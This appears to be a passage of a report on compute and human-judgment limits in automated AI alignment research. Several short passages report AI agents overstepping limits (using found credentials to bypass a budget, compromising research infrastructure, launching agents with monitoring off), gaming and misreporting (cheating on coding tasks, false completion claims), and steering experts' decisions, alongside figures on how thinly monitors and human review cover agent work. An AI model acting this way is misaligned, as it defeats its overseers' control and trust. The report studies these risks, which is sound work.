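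The table compares these projects and two invented cases on the same scale. The last column is based on 11,000 chips, one percent of OpenAI's estimated stock in October 2025.

| Kind of work | Inference per agent-hour (chip-hours) | Experiments per agent-hour (chip-hours) | Extra research if agents cost half as much | Agents that 11,000 chips can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory with no experiments (invented) | 1.6 | 0 | 100% | 6,900 |
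| One failure in a small model | 1.6 | 0.3 | about 70% | 5,800 |
| Ten failures in a 32- or 72-billion-parameter model | 1.6 | 8 | 9% | 1,150 |
| A failure that appears only over days (invented) | 1.6 | 4,500 | 0.02% | about 2 |

The 1.6 figure is probably too high. At 0.4, the lower estimate from the previous section, the chips could support about 15,000 agents on small models but about 1,300 on the larger ones. This fourfold cut in what each agent needs raises the number working on the larger models by only 14 percent. The experiment figures are a little low because they leave out most of the computing used to score each method.

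More chips don't guarantee better results on the larger models either. Chen and colleagues scored these runs by the share of the ten failures that improved, multiplied by the typical share of the gap to perfect behavior that the method closed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best score was 20 after one day and 39 by the third. The agents submitted 112 more attempts over the last 80 hours, but none that passed the researchers' checks did better. The checks rejected every higher-scoring attempt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The agents faced a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and it isn't clear that more compute would have resolved it.

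Extra searching on the small models also brought limited gains. On prompt injection, the best method improved the independent audit score by 6.6 points and the median method improved it by 6.2. On deception, the best method did no better than the median one. Chen and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that half an hour on a single chip is too little to find methods that generalize. If that is the reason, more agents would not help unless each also had more chips for experiments. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they compared only four methods for each of two failures.

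A small experiment budget also limits the kinds of research that agents try. The agents in the main runs rarely used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because it would not fit in the half hour. Chen and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 5 change only the training data when it worked on Opus 4.8, to keep each attempt fast and limit the compute it used. A separate test on sycophancy in a small model suggests that such limits can lead to worse results. Agents that could use only the simplest kind of fine-tuning closed at most 4.5 percent of the gap with data they made themselves, compared with 26.4 percent for agents free to choose any method. Each kind of agent had only one run, but the difference is large.

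### Failures that take days to appear

The last row of the table is invented, but it reflects a concern that Chen and colleagues raise. They warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

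The row is calculated for methods that each take 100 three-day runs to test, with the model under test on one chip, or 7,200 chip-hours per method. In the August study, agents produced a scored method about every 1.6 agent-hours. At that pace, each agent-hour needs 4,500 chip-hours of experiments, and one percent of OpenAI's chips could run experiments for only about two AI researchers. A sensible lab would test far fewer methods and choose them more carefully.

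In this case almost all of the experiment compute goes to running a model, not training one, so anything that reduces the chip time needed to run models saves compute on both the experiment and the researcher. If the chip time for both fell by half, the same chips would support twice as much research, whatever the ratio of *e* to *i*. The table's gain of 0.02 percent applies only if chip time falls for the agent doing the research but not for the model under test. That could easily happen, for instance if a small, efficient agent studied a large new model.

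### Theory and interpretability

Theoretical work should be at the other end of the scale, with nearly all of its compute going to inference, because a proof or a formal definition needs no training run. This was presumably the case in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. The first row of the table shows the simplest version, in which halving the cost of the agents doubles the work, though this doesn't ensure that anyone can judge the result.

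Interpretability is harder to place. Reading the internal activity of a finished model means running it, often on short pieces of text, which takes much less computing than training it. But some of the tools, such as sparse autoencoders, must themselves be trained, and the computing required grows with the size of the model under study. There seem to be no published figures for how interpretability or theory projects divide their computing, so placing them near the inference end is only a reasonable guess.

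### Trading thought for experiments

The K/(i + e) model assumes that every hour of research needs the same quantity of experiments. But with more time to think, real researchers can sometimes design a smaller experiment, stop a failing run early, or predict a result well enough to skip the test.

The August study gives a small example of using research labor to save experiment compute. Scoring ten failures with the usual benchmarks would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations of every model the agents submitted. Chen and colleagues instead used one audit that rated all ten failures from the same 548 conversations. For failures that take days to appear, they suggest saving compute by training a model to forecast whether a fix will work and by finding quick tests that predict the results of slow ones.

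Economists describe this kind of trade with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily one input replaces another. The standard formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

research effort = [γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*E* is experiment compute, *L* is research labor from people and agents together, and γ is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1. When σ is near zero, *E* and *L* must grow together, as in the fixed recipe. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

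If agents raise research labor a hundredfold while experiment compute stays the same, the increase in research effort depends on σ. Assume that *E* and *L* both start at 1 and have equal weights. If σ is 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61, and 100 raised to that power is 16.8. The average of 1 and 16.8 is 8.9, and raising 8.9 to the power 1.63 gives about 35 times the original research effort. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1. The average of 1 and 1/100 is 0.505, and its inverse gives about twice the original research effort.

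| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.89 | 7.3 | about 330 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | none |

The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1/γ, or 5 for a weight of 0.2 and 1.25 for a weight of 0.8. Work that depends little on experiments can therefore grow much more, even if nothing can replace the experiments it does need.

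### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not measure research output. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and computing that will do its research, so its response to changing prices reveals how easily one replaces the other:

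ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, so a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee. By this estimate, staff and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model allows for the possibility that, as models grow, researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current model. It replaces the quantity of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimated σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero,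 adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments achieves nothing.

The two results differ because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Operations became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew even faster, so frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. If an operation costs a tenth as much and a frontier model takes a hundred times as many of them, one such experiment costs ten times as much. In both versions, staff took a shrinking share of research spending and compute took a growing one. That shift probably means that compute is replacing staff if compute became cheaper, but that companies can't do without it if it became more expensive.

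Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The simpler one has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the simpler version were correct. The near-frontier version depends on their weakest data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". It also puts the training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data so closely.

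An error in the ratio would matter only if the ratio changed over time, because the constant in the equation would absorb a stable error. There is some reason to doubt that the ratio stayed the same. Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows experiments using much more computing than final training runs. That is hard to reconcile with the one-third figure even for that year, although the two sources may define training differently.

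The other data also have problems. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in which year. Results from the simpler version also vary. It gives 1.49 for the years since 2020, 2.30 for DeepMind alone, and 0.89 when they change how they calculate the price of compute. They describe the last result as qualitatively similar to the others, but below 1, experiments eventually set a ceiling. The estimate is close enough to 1 that the data can't settle whether the true value is above or below it.

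Both estimates are also hard to use for predicting what agents will do, because they come from years when computing per researcher rose. A developer that runs thousands of agents moves the other way, toward much more research labor per chip used for experiments, and the data include no company in that position.

### Changing the experiment budget

A more direct approach is to give agents different experiment budgets and compare the results. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du et al., 2026) did this on a small scale. Six AI models tried to improve an open model with 35 billion parameters, along with its harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. Each run had $500 for training, running the model under test, and generating data with stronger models. The research agent's own inference had a separate budget, so the $500 was close to a pure experiment budget.

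No run spent its whole budget. Over five runs each, GPT-6 Sol used 6.5 percent of its budget and Opus 5.5 used 83 percent. Agents that spent more did not consistently do better. Meng and colleagues then doubled the budget for two of the agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four scores rose, two of them by less than three percentage points. The fourth fell by six points, even though Opus 5 spent about twice as much as before. With one run of each kind, these differences could easily be noise.

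Much of the improvement came from work that needs no training. Agents that could change only the harness raised scores by 17 points on a coding benchmark and 12 points on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Agents that could change only the training data barely changed either score. The harness tests used a different starting model, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Heavier training scored lower than lighter or no training in eight of ten comparisons. Careful diagnosis apparently helped more than extra chips for training, which is the kind of substitution a high σ implies.

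In one run, Opus 5 bypassed its experiment budget by using the credentials for its own inference account, which it found in its workspace, to send requests to other models. The requests had cost about six cents when Meng and colleagues stopped the run. A developer that limits experiments but not inference would have to watch for this.

### Growth models from 2026

Two papers from 2026 treat inference as a separate input. Both examine whether AI research could enter a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI speeds up the search for still better AI even if the supply of chips and researchers stops growing.

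*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs to better algorithms. In its model, progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 percent. A shortage of either kind of compute can prevent this by weakening the link between more capable models and faster research. A rough calculation from reported productivity gains suggests that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9 percent, while self-sustaining acceleration would need at least 15 percent. The paper cautions that this return has been rising.

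Cunningham and colleagues also list figures that AI companies could publish to settle such questions, including how they divide research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference. That division is close to the ratio of *e* to *i* in the simple model, and outsiders don't know it for any leading company.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a more detailed account of inference. He divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. People do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a lot of output on one can't fully make up for a lack of another. Even with unlimited inference compute, the research that a fixed staff can produce rises by a factor of at most

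1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well one research task substitutes for another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited inference raises research output at most about sixfold. If it can do nine-tenths, the ceiling is about 370-fold. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the simple ceiling of 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of work that people must still do.

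Getting near the ceiling takes a lot of inference compute, though. As AI learns to do more kinds of tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more of them, and the supply of AI labor grows only if each chip does more useful work. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if AI's range of tasks and its efficiency both grow fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed. When he ran the model with 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent of the combinations, which he considers the more robust result.

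Tadepalli's result seems to support the idea that inference compute will be the limit, but only within a model that leaves out the main alternative. He writes that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model". The result compares how efficiently chips run agents with how many tasks the agents can do, so it can't be used to determine whether inference or experiments would run short first. If experiments are hard to replace, adding a fixed supply of them to the model would lower the ceiling and make a self-sustaining acceleration less likely.

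### From capability research to alignment research

None of these estimates is about alignment research. Whitfill and Wu used companies' total staff and estimates based on their training runs, so their σ mostly reflects how companies do capability research. The acceleration conditions in the 2026 models apply even less, because they depend on research making its own researchers more capable or cheaper to run, and a better way to reduce sycophancy does neither. Alignment research can still use the cheaper and more capable agents that capability research produces, so the same production function can describe it, but the value of σ may differ.

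The largest difference is probably the size of the models that researchers need to study. In their near-frontier version, Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well small experiments predict results at full size. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth the size of the largest, their chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Small models appear to be useful stand-ins for studying familiar alignment failures, since the methods from the August study kept working on models up to 4.7 times the size. But leading commercial models are much larger still, and in April a method that agents had found on small models gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

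Some failures may be impossible to reproduce in small experiments. If a behavior appears only in the most capable models, researchers have to run those models, and if it comes from the early stage of training, they may have to repeat part of that stage. Capability researchers have the same problem, since some ideas work only at large scale.

Rare events are a particular problem for alignment research. A capability benchmark usually measures an average, which a few hundred questions can estimate fairly well. A safety researcher may need to know whether a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. Seeing ten cases would take about 100,000 tasks, and checking whether a fix had worked would take even more. Chen and colleagues want better ways to estimate such low probabilities, partly because agents can't reduce a failure that they almost never observe. Without them, an alignment project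 could need more experiment compute than a capability project on the same model.

A developer may be able to increase experiment compute more easily for alignment research than for larger fields, because alignment research starts from a smaller share. If it has 2 percent of the developer's computing, the developer could multiply that fivefold by moving 8 percent of its total computing from other work. A field that already uses half of the chips can at most double its share. The calculation in which research labor rises a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed is therefore too pessimistic for alignment research, if the developer is willing to move the chips.

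## Human judgment as a competing limit

A developer can give alignment research more chips by reallocating them, but it can't get more good judgment that way. Someone has to choose the questions, build the tests that score the answers, and decide whether a result is right, and people still do most of this. If agents work faster than people can direct them and check their results, extra compute adds little because human judgment is the limit.

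People could hold the research back by being slow, in which case the important number is the share of the work they must do themselves. They might also be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and then more time would not help.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can divide among themselves. The rest takes as long as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies this rule, now called Amdahl's law, to companies that use AI. If people must do a share *s* of a project, and agents do the rest *k* times as fast as people would, then

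speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

If people must do 10 percent of the work and agents are 50 times as fast at the other 90 percent, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. A project that used to take 100 days now takes just under 12, and people's work takes up 10 of them. Adding agents cannot shorten those 10 days, which gives the tenfold ceiling described at the start of the report.

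| People's share of the work | Agents 50 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 50.3 | 100 |

When people do 10 percent of the work, doubling the agents' speed raises the speed-up by only 8 percent, while halving the people's share raises it by about 70 percent. When people do 1 percent of the work, doubling the agents' speed raises the speed-up by 50 percent. Compute therefore becomes valuable again once people have little left to do.

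The ceiling also applies to the number of projects. A researcher who must do a tenth of the work on each project can take on at most ten times as many, however many agents are available.

Anthropic expects that 100-person companies could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 1 percent of the work in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second. Anthropic suggests that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work today, which would limit the speedup to between 11 and 100 times if people kept doing that part.

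The law treats *s* as fixed, but in research it may grow. If agents try 50 ideas where a person would have tried five, people have 50 results to read. Anthropic has already had this problem in its software work, where human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

### How long agents wait for people

AI companies haven't published a value for *s*, but they have published figures on how often agents need people. The best known comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Claude spends 80 percent of session time waiting for people. Pistillo and colleagues quote this figure.

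The Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a different version, in which waiting for people causes 80 percent of session delays. In the first version, from Pistillo and colleagues, a ten-hour session includes eight hours of waiting for people. In Fortune's version, it would include only 48 minutes if the delays totaled an hour. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's own wording, so their version is more likely to be right.

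SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington site that analyzes records of Claude and Codex sessions, provides an independent check. In its public data, waiting for people took up 91.6 percent of session time, or 6.8 hours of an average 7.5-hour session. But the median reply came after about 86 seconds, and nine in ten came within about 15 minutes. The average wait was around 40 minutes because people left some sessions open for hours or days, in one case for a month.

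If Anthropic's sessions follow the same pattern, much of the 80 percent is nights, meetings and forgotten windows, so work would not go five times as fast if people always replied at once. An idle agent also uses almost no inference, while an idle researcher costs $150 an hour. It therefore makes sense for agents to wait for people, and a high idle share is to be expected.

Long waits do waste some inference compute. Developers cache an agent's processed record for a limited time, and if a reply comes after that, the model has to process the record again. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, reading a 200,000-token record from the cache costs 4 cents, while processing and storing it again costs about $1.

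Reading may be a more serious limit than replying. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, work they call "meta-work". By August 2026, agents at the company worked about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to one in research, so researchers presumably can't read most of what their agents produce.

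### How often people step in

OpenAI found that, in roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks took human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

The figure is hard to convert into a share of the work because a ten-second correction counts the same as an afternoon spent fixing a failed analysis. If the typical intervention is short, people do far less than 10 percent of the work on these tasks. The figure also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and leaves out the time they spent choosing them.

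Human interventions are becoming less common. Anthropic reports that the average number per internal coding session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In OpenAI's later figures, agents also finish more tasks unaided, although the company warns, according to Infobae, that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

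Fewer interventions could mean that agents need less help or that people have stopped looking closely. One reason to worry about the second is that, according to TechRadar, OpenAI says work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

### How much people review

People review a tiny share of what agents do. Using OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its coding agents, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the company's monitoring systems passed between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions to people for review.

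The estimated share of transcripts that people read is lower still at Anthropic. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. According to its August 2026 risk report, people read about 50 a week, or roughly one in every one to two million. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

These figures count only reviews by staff who look for dangerous behavior. They leave out researchers who start an agent and read its results, so they don't measure how much research people check, and they are weak evidence of whether people catch bad research. They do show how completely Anthropic and OpenAI already depend on AI monitors to find misbehavior.

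Human reviewers may also have little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would take about two years to review them. Staff could surely work faster in an emergency, and 50 may be how many Anthropic chooses to read, not the most it could. Still, agents would keep working while the queue grew. In a real incident at OpenAI in September 2026, a monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

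### Choosing questions and building tests

Africa expects two skills to stay scarce, which he calls formalization (making vague worries precise) and strategic judgment. One example of formalization is defining "deceptive alignment" (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) clearly enough to write a test for it and trust that the test measures the right thing. Strategic judgment includes deciding which research directions matter and how much to trust a model given several kinds of evidence.

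Africa thinks that an AI system can help by proposing 20 possible formalizations, but that a person has to pick the one that captures the real concern. He guesses that this help roughly doubles the speed of the work. If formalization and judgment take up 20 percent of a project, doubling their speed raises the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law from five times to ten times. That is useful, but much smaller than the gains from automating everything else.

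He acknowledges that the evidence for this forecast is thin. He knows of no good benchmark for formalization, and his main evidence on strategic judgment is that hardly anyone claims AI can do it. He also describes developments that would prove him wrong, such as tools that quickly turn a formalization into testable predictions.

People may have to do routine technical work for longer than Africa forecast. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all of it for most alignment tasks within six to twelve months. By October, OpenAI's agents could handle 79 percent of the monitoring of training runs unaided, but only 35 percent of launching them and 25 percent of writing inference code. Alignment work may be easier than OpenAI's engineering, however.

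Newer evidence on research ideas mostly supports him, especially for safety. Infobae reports where OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Researchers may overstate their own contributions, and one of them had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

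Anthropic tested a narrower kind of judgment, the choice of what to do next in an investigation. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better 51 percent of the time and the newer Mythos Preview's 64 percent.

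In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. This suggests that a model can give good advice to a researcher who has gone wrong, but that letting it overrule good researchers could make their work worse. The test also did not measure whether a model can choose a research agenda.

Good human judgment becomes more valuable when execution takes few resources. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most of the planning decisions while Claude made most of the execution decisions. Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew the subject well.

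Wen and colleagues at Anthropic expect test design to be the next bottleneck, and it may be the best use of human expertise. A good test takes human time only once, so people don't have to check every result by hand. In the August study, a few human-chosen benchmarks per failure were enough to score 1,601 methods, so the human time per method was probably very small.

That arrangement works only for outcome-gradable problems, and only while the tests measure what people care about. A flaw in a test can spoil every result that agents optimize against it, so people save time on checking results only if they also spend time checking the test.

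### Results that people cannot judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that people's accuracy could matter more than their speed. Automated research might convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the research agents is trying to deceive anyone.

Before a developer uses a new agent, alignment research must produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues consider, each generation of agents helps assess the next, so an error in one assessment can carry over to later ones.

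The next premise is that this work includes tasks that people judge badly. Some tasks have no precise criteria but are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photo contains a bus. Others also lack clear criteria, but people misjudge them in systematic ways. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one. Researchers can't test this by giving the capable model a chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect measures.

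Another such task is combining evidence whose errors are related. Studies by copies of one model depend on the same training, and often on the same methods and assumptions. In an invented example, a developer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be scheming or not, and gives it ten tests. An honest model always passes each test, while a scheming model passes each one half the time.

If the agent passes all ten tests and the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and a scheming agent passes every test when the assumption is false, the probability is about 9 percent. A thousand more tests that rely on that assumption would leave the probability at about 9 percent, so spending more agent-hours on them would not make the developer safer.

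Bowkis and colleagues then argue that errors will be harder to find in automated research than in human research. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They produce far more work to check, their errors are more alike, and some of their arguments may eventually be too complex for anyone to follow.

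Other sciences recover from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a developer that wrongly concludes a very capable model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Agents would therefore have to do the fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, and unreliable human approval can't train them to do that.

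The premises about related errors seem strong, since the arithmetic holds whoever does the research. The claim that errors will be harder to detect in automated research is less certain. Bowkis and colleagues cite Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are easy to catch. They are concerned about harder tasks, where nobody can yet measure how many errors go undetected.

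The unfamiliar mistakes of AI systems could also help, because if people and agents miss different things, checking by both will catch more than checking by either alone. The comparison with human research is also only part of a developer's decision, because without agents the developer would still have to assess its next model, with much less evidence.

### Institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automated alignment, which assumes that alignment research is limited by a lack of capability and will therefore speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some researchers and forecasters have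 concluded from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

Pistillo and colleagues give examples of capacity that companies have yet to build. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones. Outsiders have tested both companies' AI monitors, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who act on the monitors' warnings.

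The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays and recording how often they notice. Pistillo and colleagues suggest similarly hiding deliberate flaws in agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people.

More chips would not produce these standards or trained reviewers, and a developer that waited until the critical period began might not have time to develop them. The institutional objection is therefore quite persuasive about timing, but less so as a claim that institutions always move slowly. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down part of its training system soon after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with new restrictions, though stopping a system is much easier than judging whether a large body of research is right.

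### Turning review into an inference cost

AI can take over some of the checking too. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before merging them. If AI reviewers can do this for research, part of the limit shifts from human judgment to inference compute.

Suppose a team has 100 hours of human judgment a month, and each study takes 2 of those hours and 100 chip-hours of inference, as in the table at the start of the report. Suppose also that AI reviewers cut the human time to half an hour per study, and that the team has plenty of chips for experiments.

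| How the team checks each study | Inference per study (chip-hours) | Studies finished with 8,000 chip-hours | Studies finished with 24,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the checking | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Three AI reviews, 20 chip-hours each | 160 | 50 | 150 |
| Ten AI reviews, 20 chip-hours each | 300 | 26 | 80 |
| Three AI reviews that each redo the study | 400 | 20 | 60 |

When people do all the checking, their time limits the team to 50 studies, even if its inference triples. With AI reviewers, inference is the limit in every case. The smaller team gains no output from AI reviewers and loses some if it wants thorough reviews, while the larger one can triple its output. Reviews that redo a study would also use its experiment compute again.

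The number of reviews a developer needs depends on how much each one catches. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. If every review had an independent one-in-three chance of catching an error, it would take eight reviews to miss fewer than 5 percent of errors. If each review used a fifth as much inference as the original work, eight reviews would multiply the inference needed per result by 2.6.

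The result of that calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the reviewers are independent. If all eight have the same blind spots, the last seven catch nothing the first one missed, and the developer pays 2.6 times as much for the protection of one review. Reviewers built on another company's model should share fewer blind spots with the agents, but perhaps not many fewer, given how little changed when the Princeton-led team switched to a different company's model.

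### Where AI review falls short

AI review is most promising for tasks such as checking a proof or finding a bug, where it is clear whether the reviewer is right. In open-ended research, noticing a problem is often easier than knowing how much it matters. When agents in the Princeton-led study reviewed their own drafts, they were better at finding problems than at judging their importance. Running more copies of the agents would have produced longer lists of faults, but not necessarily better rankings of them.

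Researchers have proposed scalable oversight methods to help people supervise work they can't judge directly. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim until they reach a point that a person can settle. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods would help if the smaller questions they produce were easier to judge than the original one. But some of those questions would still be fuzzy, and existing methods have no good way to combine many uncertain answers whose errors are related. If ten studies share a false assumption, judges could approve each one after a debate and the developer could still end up with the wrong overall estimate.

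The alternative is to train agents on tasks that people can score and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For instance, one could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then ask it to design a better test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't confirm that the skill has carried over if they can't judge the new test.

Having a person make the final decision may be less of a safeguard than it sounds. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which experts made research decisions with the help of AI agents. The researchers had secretly assigned each agent an option to favor, and the experts chose that option 86 percent of the time. It is hard to tell how much the agents swayed them without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but a person who mostly approves an agent's recommendations adds little independent checking.

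AI reviewers may also fail in ways that more inference can't fix. OpenAI's agents have started other agents with monitoring turned off, which leaves a monitor unable to review their work. If a model were scheming, copies of it used as reviewers might cooperate with one another.

A developer may therefore decide to keep people in charge of some decisions, such as whether to deploy a new model, even when agents could make them faster. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to put such developers at a disadvantage, and Amdahl's law shows why. With agents 50 times as fast as people, cutting the human share of the work from 10 percent to 9 raises the overall speed-up from about 8.5 times to 9.2. Cutting it from 1 percent to zero raises the speed-up from about 34 times to 50, so the pressure to remove people is greatest when there is almost no human checking left.

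## Dividing inference between capability and safety work

A developer with capable agents and enough people to direct them still has to divide its chips among serving paying customers, capability research and alignment research. Both kinds of research need chips for agents and for experiments. Most published figures are for safety work, a wider category that also includes monitoring agents and preventing misuse.

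### Equal value from the last chip

A fixed stock of chips produces the most value when the last chip in each use adds the same amount. Suppose the last chip serving customers adds $40 of value a day and the last chip in capability research adds $60. Moving one chip from customers to research gains $20 a day. As the developer moves more chips, its researchers use up their best ideas and it starts to turn away higher-paying customers, so the gap narrows. The developer should stop when the two values are equal, and the same rule applies to safety work.

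If each doubling of the chips given to a use adds a fixed amount of value, called that use's weight, the best division gives each use chips in proportion to its weight. A company with weights of 50 for customers, 47.5 for capability research and 2.5 for safety research would put 2.5 percent of its chips into safety, or 5 percent of its research chips. If society as a whole gave safety a weight of 10 and the other two uses the same weights as the company, the best division would give safety 9.3 percent of all chips and about 17 percent of research chips.

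A company is likely to value safety less than society does, partly because its owners can lose at most what the company is worth. If a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, cutting the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 billion to the world and $1 billion to the owners. Rivals also benefit from alignment results that a company publishes, while it can keep a capability advance to itself. And if it moves chips from capability work to safety work, it may fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

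For some failures, a company's commercial interest is much closer to society's. Customers won't pay for an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page or fakes its test results, so a company has good reason to fix prompt injection and reward hacking. It has less reason to study scheming, which customers might not notice until it did serious damage. Capability research also has benefits that the company can't charge for, such as better medicines, so society may value that research more than the company does too. That would narrow the difference between the company's preferred split and society's, but probably wouldn't remove it.

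### Which use should give up the chips

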